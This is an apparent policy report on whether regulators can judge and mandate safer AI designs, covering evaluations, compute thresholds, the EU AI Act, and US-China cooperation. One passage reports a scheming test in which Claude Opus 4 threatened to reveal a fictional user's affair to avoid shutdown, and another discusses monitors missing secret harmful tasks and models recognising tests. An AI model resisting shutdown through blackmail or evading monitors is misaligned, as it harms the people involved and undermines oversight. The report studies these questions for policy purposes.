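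A company can mislead a regulator without lying. It might run 20 tests on its design and publish the 12 with good results, or lobby for a standard its own models already meet. The EPA could check carmakers' claims against the catalyst makers' claims. An AI regulator could ask LawZero or Guide Labs about the large developers' designs, but each has its own design to promote.

Compulsory disclosure would help only if officials could use what they received. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues warn in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that disclosure rules may demand information that nobody can collect, and that agencies need technical staff to verify what companies do disclose. Writing soon after President Biden's 2023 order on AI, they thought no American agency was in a position to audit AI systems or had the resources to do so. Europe and California have since begun to require reports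 on risks and serious incidents, but someone still has to judge whether the tests behind a company's conclusions were sound.

### What a test can predict

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has shown that it can make such judgements. In July 2025 it criticised scheming evaluations, which test whether a model will secretly work against people's wishes. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that AISI complained many of these tests relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. AISI compared them to 1970s studies in which researchers, excited by the idea of talking to apes, read too much into chimpanzees' use of sign language.

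In one well-known test, Anthropic gave models access to the emails of a fictional user who was having an affair and planned to shut them down. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. The researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had closed off the model's other options one by one. They defend such tests as a way to find out what a model is capable of. But a regulator comparing two designs needs to know which is more likely to misbehave. To learn that, it would have to run the same test on models that differ only in design.

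Even a careful comparison may not apply outside the laboratory. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that more factors affect the results as testers move from a single model to a system and then to groups of agents. This matters for rules on architecture because a model that does well alone may behave differently once a customer connects it to tools and other agents.

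Tests also cover only existing models. Suppose a public laboratory builds designs A and B at two sizes, gives the models secret harmful tasks, and records how many a monitor misses. The last two rows of the table assume that the trends continue.

| Computing power used in training | Missed with design A | Missed with design B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit, tested | 4% | 6% |
| 10 units, tested | 8% | 9% |
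| 100 units, not yet built | 16% | 13.5% |
| 1,000 units, not yet built | 32% | 20% |

Design A is safer at both sizes the laboratory can test, but the share missed doubles for A with each tenfold increase in computing power and rises by only half for B. If that continues, B will be safer in the more powerful models that worry people most, and a regulator that looked only at the ranking in the tests would choose the wrong design for them. A regulator that considered the trend would still have only two measurements of each design, which is a weak basis for a forecast. A new ability, such as recognising a test, could also change either trend.

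### Easy to change, hard to judge

If regulators wait to see how each design turns out in practice, they may learn which is safer too late to act on it easily. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this problem in 1980. While a technology is young, people can still change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

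Unlike the transformer, which is at the late stage of this dilemma, latent reasoning is still at the early stage. Banning it now would disrupt little, but the case for a ban rests mostly on theory. The dispute over Astra also showed how little outsiders can establish about a design, even after its release.

Early fears can also be wrong. Guha and colleagues recall that in 2010 a company announced what its chief executive called the first life form "out of a computer". Congress held a hearing, and commentators worried that amateurs would soon make new germs at home. Years later, most amateur biologists were still learning the basics. Strict rules based on those fears would have restricted mostly harmless work.

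*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, accepts that the dilemma is real but argues that it is less disabling than Collingridge suggested. It finds that governments have done well with new products that cause harm in familiar ways, such as a new engine whose exhaust follows the same chemistry as an old one's. They have also done well with nuclear power and civil aviation. Disasters in those industries are rare and their risk is hard to calculate, but competent organisations run the systems and can build in several layers of protection. Governments have had more trouble with newly identified causes of harm, with risks that depend heavily on how people behave, and with loosely defined technologies that spread widely.

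AI has all three of those difficult features. One helpful similarity to nuclear power is that only a few companies build frontier models. A regulator could therefore require those companies to take precautions that would be useful whichever design proved safer, such as stopping agents from spending money without approval.

### A planner who learns by using

Even a government that controlled every choice of design could end up with the worse one. It would face something like the two-armed bandit problem in mathematics, in which a gambler doesn't know how well either of two slot machines pays. Each pull may win money and also gives him information. He has to decide how many more coins to spend on the machine that has paid less so far, in case that was only bad luck.

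*Tortoises and Hares* (Cowan, 1991) models a central authority that faces a similar choice between technologies, but in this model the technologies also improve with use.

Suppose a health service starts one AI project a year. Luck aside, design A would score 10 on its first project and design B would score 12, but nobody knows this. Each use of a design adds 1 to its next score, and luck can add or subtract a few points. In the first year the service tries A, gets 3 points of good luck and scores 13. In the second it tries B, gets 3 points of bad luck and scores 9, so in the third it goes back to A.

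One bad year proves little, so a careful planner would give B another chance. But another trial of B sacrifices more points every year, because A keeps improving. After ten uses, A's next score would be 20 with average luck, while B, used once, would score 13. Even if somebody then proved that B had been the better design all along, the service should stay with A, because B would improve no faster than A and would never catch up.

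Cowan found that central control can produce better results on average than a free market. A private buyer has less reason than a government to pay for a second trial of a technology, because later buyers would get much of the benefit. Even under central control, though, one technology comes to dominate, and it may not be the best. In the simulations in his thesis, *Backing the Wrong Horse*, stronger learning effects made the winner emerge sooner and made it more likely to be inferior. His case study was the light-water reactor.

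The safety of AI would be harder to learn than the scores in this example. A hospital finds out within months whether a system is fast and useful, but a rare disaster may not happen for decades. A design with a 1% chance of disaster each year has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one, and a design with a 0.1% yearly chance has about a 99% chance. If a regulator at first thinks a design is equally likely to be either kind, ten years with no disaster should lower its estimate that the design is the more dangerous kind only from 50% to 48%. Meanwhile, ten years of use would have made the design cheaper and harder to replace.

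### How sure does a regulator need to be?

Since officials will never be certain, it helps to work out how often they would need to be right. Take as the starting point a market in which both designs stay in use. Suppose that imposing the safer design on everyone would gain society 1 unit compared with that, and imposing the other would lose 3. If p is the chance that the regulator chooses correctly, the expected result is

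p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3

This is above zero only if p is more than 75%, so a regulator that would choose correctly two times in three should not impose either design.

The answer changes if the market won't keep both designs. As Arthur showed, a market can lock itself into an inefficient technology without any help from the government. Suppose developers will all settle on one of the two designs, and the chance that they settle on the safer one is only 40% because it costs more to run. With the same gains and losses, the expected result of leaving them alone is

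0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4

A mandate now has to do better than −1.4 instead of zero, so the regulator only needs to be right more than 40% of the time, and choosing between the two designs at random would make it right 50% of the time.

That conclusion is too favorable to regulators if a bad law is harder to correct than a bad market outcome. A company can abandon a design when it sees a better one, unless the law requires it to keep the old one. If a wrong mandate loses 5 units instead of 3, the regulator needs to be right more than 60% of the time.

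| What happens without a mandate | Loss from a wrong mandate | How often the regulator must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Both designs stay in use | 3 | More than 75% |
| The market settles on one, with a 40% chance of the safer | 3 | More than 40% |
| The market settles on one, with a 40% chance of the safer | 5 | More than 60% |

The figures are invented, but they show why people who agree about the evidence can disagree about mandates. Someone who expects rival AI designs to keep competing will want strong evidence before the government chooses one, while someone who thinks developers are about to settle on a dangerous design will accept much weaker evidence.

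### Rules that need less knowledge

A performance standard lets officials avoid choosing a design. Fruits, Sperry and Stout (2025), in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, suggest judging a driverless car by whether it can keep its lane, avoid obstacles and respond to traffic signals. (The center receives money from companies on both sides of such debates.) Officials could apply this standard without knowing how the car does these things, but they would have to know what safe driving looks like. For a frontier model, they would have to know which test results indicate safe behaviour, including in models more capable than any they had tested.

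Under Ball's proposal for private certification, licensed private auditors could pay specialists more than a government can and keep up with each company's methods. Officials would then have to judge the auditors, which is Hayek's problem of choosing the experts. Guha and colleagues call it notoriously difficult to ensure that outside auditors are independent and their audits accurate. Developers who choose their own auditor have a reason to prefer a lenient one. If one auditor fails one model in ten and another fails one in 100, the second may be lenient or may have more careful clients. Officials could test for leniency by planting a known fault in a model and checking whether each auditor detects it, but the government would need its own skilled testers to do that.

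American policy in late 2026 relied on private evaluators but did not license them. In September, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House document pledging to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR found that evaluators still had no uniform rules and were in a weak position relative to the companies they assessed. According to CNBC, nobody had settled who would pay evaluators, how much access they would get or whom they would report to.

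Governments could also support several designs at once. Genus and Stirling list keeping options open among Collingridge's own remedies, because a society with alternatives does not have to rely on any one technology. The cost depends on how many alternatives it keeps and for how long. With average luck, the health service in the earlier example would get these total scores from 20 projects:

- 430 if it used only B, the better design;
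- 390 if it used only A;
- 310 if it used each design ten times.

Splitting the projects equally gives a worse total than choosing the wrong design, because neither design gets enough use to improve much. The service would do better, scoring 409, if it tried each design once, correctly identified B and used it for the other 18 projects. The scores leave out rare disasters, and protection against those might justify keeping a second design for longer. Still, they suggest that a government should test rival designs in research projects before it tries to divide a whole market between them. The government would have to know which designs to try and which results should end a trial.

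Mistakes would matter less if rules expired or came up for regular review, as Fruits and colleagues recommend for all future AI regulation. They quote two colleagues who want regulators to design the regulatory process to allow for mistakes. But letting a rule expire does not undo its effects. If a law required design B for five years, engineers would have five more years of experience with B by the time the law expired, and design A might no longer be able to compete.

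A review also needs evidence, which a mandate can prevent anyone from gathering. While the law required everyone to use B, nobody would learn how A performed in newer models. Fruits and colleagues favour waivers and pilot programmes, which could let a few developers keep testing A under supervision. Officials would also have to decide from the start what evidence would make them change the rule. Otherwise the companies that had invested in B could dismiss any result in A's favour as inconclusive.

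## Could a rule survive fast progress and foreign competition?

A review date for a rule about AI design helps only if the review happens before new technology makes the rule outdated. The rule also has to work when companies in other countries are free to ignore it.

### Two clocks

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time it takes skilled people. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic later put the doubling time at about four months. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and the best models have reached that point, so these measurements can't show whether the trend has continued.

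European law has moved more slowly. The table draws on *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026.

| Date | Step in the EU AI Act |
|---|---|
| 2021 | The European Commission proposes the law |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the final Act, with an added chapter on general-purpose models |
| August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models begin |
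| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices and lifts |

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But these powers took effect about five years after the first proposal.

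The high-risk duties were also due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, and Hunton's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) records that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. Uses such as recruitment got 16 more months, which is a long time in AI. In that time, the length of task that models can complete would grow about fivefold if it doubles every seven months, 16-fold if it doubles every four months, and about 44-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

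Missing technical standards were one of the main reasons for the delay. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026. The Commission had not yet asked for any standards for general-purpose models. A rule favouring interpretable or monitorable designs would also need a standard to define those terms and set a test. Engineers agree less about how to define and test these properties than about quality management.

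In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems in the first place.

The postponement also gives companies a reason to keep old designs. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that high-risk systems already in use when the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A private lender that installs an opaque scoring system in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties by keeping that system unchanged, but might become subject to them if it switched to a more interpretable one.

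### How thresholds go out of date

Many AI rules apply only above a certain amount of computing power. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 calculations. A fixed threshold like this can be too high or too low.

A fixed compute threshold covers more models as developers spend more on training. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted about 30 public models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations in April 2025, and two with more than 10^26. They forecast 103 to 306 models above the lower threshold by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above the higher one. Not all of these would fall under the EU AI Act, since some may never be sold in Europe. But if the forecast is right, an office staffed to examine 30 models would have several times as much work by then.

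More efficient methods let dangerous models fall below the threshold, and a cap on computing power would have the same problem. A regulator could end up examining hundreds of unremarkable models while missing a small, dangerous one.

Cost thresholds also shift as computing gets cheaper. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that used more than 10^26 calculations and cost more than $100 million to train. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security projected that the price of 10^26 calculations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. At the 2029 price, $100 million would buy about 3.2 × 10^26 calculations, so the law's effective threshold would have roughly tripled without an amendment. Legislators removed a clause in an early draft that would have worked better over time, because it also covered any model likely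 to perform as well as one above the threshold.

Kumar and Manning suggest tying the threshold to the largest training run so far. They expect that a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's computing power would apply to about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which would keep the regulator's workload steady. But the threshold would rise as the largest runs grew, so a design that needed scrutiny one year could escape it the next, although it was no less dangerous.

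The European Commission can also change the EU threshold without a full new vote in Parliament, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes. But the Act has no formula for updating the threshold automatically, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so each change needs a new decision that companies can lobby against.

A limit on opaque serial depth might last longer than one on computing power. If Pachocki was right about GPT-6 Astra, the depth of OpenAI's leading model has at most doubled since GPT-4 in 2023. At fourfold growth a year, computing power would have increased more than a hundredfold in the same period. Adopting latent reasoning could still increase depth a thousandfold, but the limit would be meant to catch that change.

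### Turning the penalty into a delay

The cost of a safer design can be expressed as time. Suppose a safer design needs k times as much computing power as an ordinary one to reach the same ability, and better methods cut the computing power needed for any given ability by a factor of g each year. A developer with a fixed budget can build a safer model as capable as today's best ordinary one when efficiency has improved k-fold. After t years it has improved by g^t, so the delay is

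t = ln(k) / ln(g) years

where ln is the natural logarithm. Nobody knows g precisely, so the table gives two values.

| Computing power needed, compared with an ordinary design | Delay if efficiency triples each year | Delay if it grows sixfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 months | 5 months |
| 10 times | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 100 times | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 1,000 times | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |

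The last two rows cover the range that Gao and colleagues estimated for their sparse models.

These delays matter because competitors follow the leaders closely. The best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are usually only months behind the frontier. If the gap is six months, a safer design stays ahead of open-weight models only if it needs less than 1.7 times the usual computing power, assuming efficiency triples each year, or less than 2.4 times if efficiency grows sixfold. A law requiring a design that needed ten times the usual computing power would leave the companies that obeyed it selling models worse than the free ones. Readable reasoning stays well within these limits as long as the monitorability tax is low.

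Faster progress shortens the delay, but rivals also improve more during each month of it, so a shorter delay does not necessarily make safer designs easier to require. Whatever the value of g, the developer of the safer design has the equivalent of 1/k of its rivals' computing power at any given moment.

The formula assumes that both designs benefit equally from new methods. It may underestimate the safer design's disadvantage, because most engineers are trying to improve the transformer, or overestimate it, because research could reduce k. The formula also assumes that k is the same for small and large models, which nobody has shown for sparse ones.

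The calculation also assumes a fixed budget. Kumar and Manning report that the computing power used to train models has grown four- to fivefold a year. If both developers increased their computing power fourfold a year while efficiency tripled, the safer developer would reach any given level of ability 11 months after its rival, even with a tenfold efficiency penalty. It would, however, need the money to pay for that extra computing power.

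The formula leaves out the cost of using the model. If the safer model also needs ten times the computing power for each answer, customers will keep paying for the extra computing power long after the model has caught up in ability.

### Ways around a rule

A developer could move its training abroad to avoid a rule, but the EU's AI Act applies to models sold in the EU wherever they were trained. To avoid the Act, the developer would also have to give up European customers or make them wait for new models.

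Computing moves across borders more easily than factories do. Earlier US controls covered where advanced American chips were sent, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries' data centres. In November 2026 the US government acted to stop this. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need a licence to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, though American companies are exempt.

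LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* points out that Chinese companies already build models near the frontier, so they could catch up and eventually take the lead if the United States alone slowed down. The same would happen if the United States alone required an expensive design.

Models with open weights are the hardest to control, because nobody can recall the copies once a developer has published them. A government can forbid its own companies to offer such a model as a service, but it cannot easily stop people from running it privately. Private use defeats a rule meant to keep dangerous models from criminals, but it does much less damage to the American rule on credit refusals, because a lender that downloads a Chinese model must still give rejected applicants specific reasons. Rules for banks, hospitals and courts can therefore survive foreign competition better than rules for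 developers.

A company can also use a model internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. California's SB 53 covers some of this use, but weakly. Large developers must send summaries of their risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months, but LawAI explains that the law does not specify what the summaries must contain or require the underlying data. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the reporting duty covers only assessments that have been done, so a company that does fewer has less to report.

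Companies' internal use of their models could matter more for rules about architecture than for most other regulation. If a less readable model sped up a company's own research, the company would gain the advantage the rule was meant to deny it.

### What the ozone treaty had

Rules about technology can survive international competition. The 1987 Montreal Protocol restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were destroying the ozone layer that protects people from ultraviolet light. These gases were then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the treaty, and the world has almost stopped making CFCs.

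In 1987, manufacturers lacked substitutes for some uses, but they had promising candidates, and the treaty meant they could expect a market for them. One group of substitutes, HFCs, later proved to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the members agreed to reduce those too.

The treaty penalized countries that stayed out. Members had to stop buying CFCs from them, and later had to stop selling CFCs to them. Each country that joined reduced the trade available to those outside, so joining became more attractive as membership grew. This is the same mechanism as Arthur's increasing returns, but here it was used deliberately.

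Members also had to review the evidence at least every four years, and they could tighten the limits on chemicals already listed without ratifying a new treaty. They originally agreed only to halve the use of the main CFCs, but within three years they had decided to phase them out. Developing countries received ten extra years to comply and, from the early 1990s, money from richer members to pay for the change.

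| What the Montreal Protocol had | What AI has in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Substitutes close to the market | Readable reasoning, and interpretable models for narrow tasks. No finished substitute for a frontier agent |
| Trade limits on non-members | American controls on chips, which aim to keep a lead over China and do not depend on a buyer's choice of design |
| Scheduled scientific review | An EU threshold that officials can revise, but no treaty to attach a review to |
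| Aid and extra time for poorer countries | Nothing comparable for safer designs |

Compliance would also be harder to check for AI than for CFCs, because a model's architecture leaves no trace comparable to a gas in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China by sampling the air in neighbouring countries, and emissions then fell. For AI, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that existing rules have no independent technical way to verify even the amount of computing power a developer reports, which is much simpler to establish than how a model reasons.

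CFCs were also a small part of the economy. Some governments now expect AI to decide the balance of military power, which none expected of CFCs.

### Where cooperation stands

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the next summit that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

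The summit took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026), which limits how AI is used but not how it is designed. President Trump said in a speech in Shenzhen the same day that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026).

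At home, the Trump administration prefers agreements with companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the voluntary White House accord of September covers internal controls and board oversight as well as outside audits. The signatories have since agreed with the administration to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls are supposed to catch models that get into computer systems in unexpected ways. A company could meet all of these commitments with any architecture.

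In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development of frontier AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a deal with China under which both countries would test models before release, limit how fast AI could be used to improve AI, and be able to pause together. He also proposed stricter controls on China's access to chips.

LawAI thinks these proposals conflict. If China expected a permanent chip shortage, it would have little reason to give up AI-assisted research, its best chance of finding methods that need fewer chips. LawAI would offer China equal access to chips in return for a shared limit on the pace of AI progress. It compares this to the nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, which gave the two sides roughly equal numbers of weapons.

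The conflict is sharper for rules on architecture. Chip controls push Chinese developers towards designs that use the least computing power, and a country short of chips is the least likely to accept a design that needs ten times as many. LawAI's exchange would help, as aid did in the ozone treaty. But the United States would have to accept China having AI as good as its own, and it was tightening its controls three days before the Shenzhen summit.

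A shared limit on pace would also reduce the commercial risk of adopting a safer design, since rivals would not be racing ahead during the delay. However, it would not determine which design developers adopt.

### Do a few companies and chipmakers make steering easier?

Some people think AI is easier to steer than its fast progress suggests, because much of it depends on a few suppliers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* argues that rules on computing power let officials intervene before a developer finishes training a model. Nvidia, the main supplier of advanced chips, signed the White House accord alongside five large AI developers, so the government could gather the main American companies in one room in December. The EPA had a similar advantage with carmakers.

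A group of chip-producing countries could copy the ozone treaty's trade limits, selling advanced chips only to countries that accepted common rules and inspections. It might start from a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains. The United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, signed it on 15 November, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. The signatories did not include Taiwan, which makes most of the leading-edge chips, or the Netherlands, where ASML, the company that makes the machines used to print them, is based.

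Others argue that this concentration is temporary and that regulators may misread it. Kumar and Manning expect more developers to train models at the largest scale in the coming years. Efficiency gains let smaller companies reach last year's frontier, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists distillation and splitting training runs among the ways to avoid a threshold. Concentration can also give companies power over the government. If only a few companies can build frontier models and officials regard those models as vital to national security, a threat to ban one is hard to believe. The same was true when judges considered shutting down much of the car industry.

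Chip controls also don't work well for choosing between designs, because the same chip can run a model that reasons in readable text or one that reasons internally. To influence architecture, sellers would have to limit access to buyers who let inspectors see how their models work.

Governments have the most influence over the newest models, because at first only a few companies can build them. If open-weight developers follow within months, a rule that covers only the leading companies can affect which design reaches a new level of ability first, but not which designs other people use a year later. That head start is still useful if governments and companies use it to fix vulnerable software or build better monitors, but much less useful if the danger comes from anyone, anywhere, running a model of that ability.
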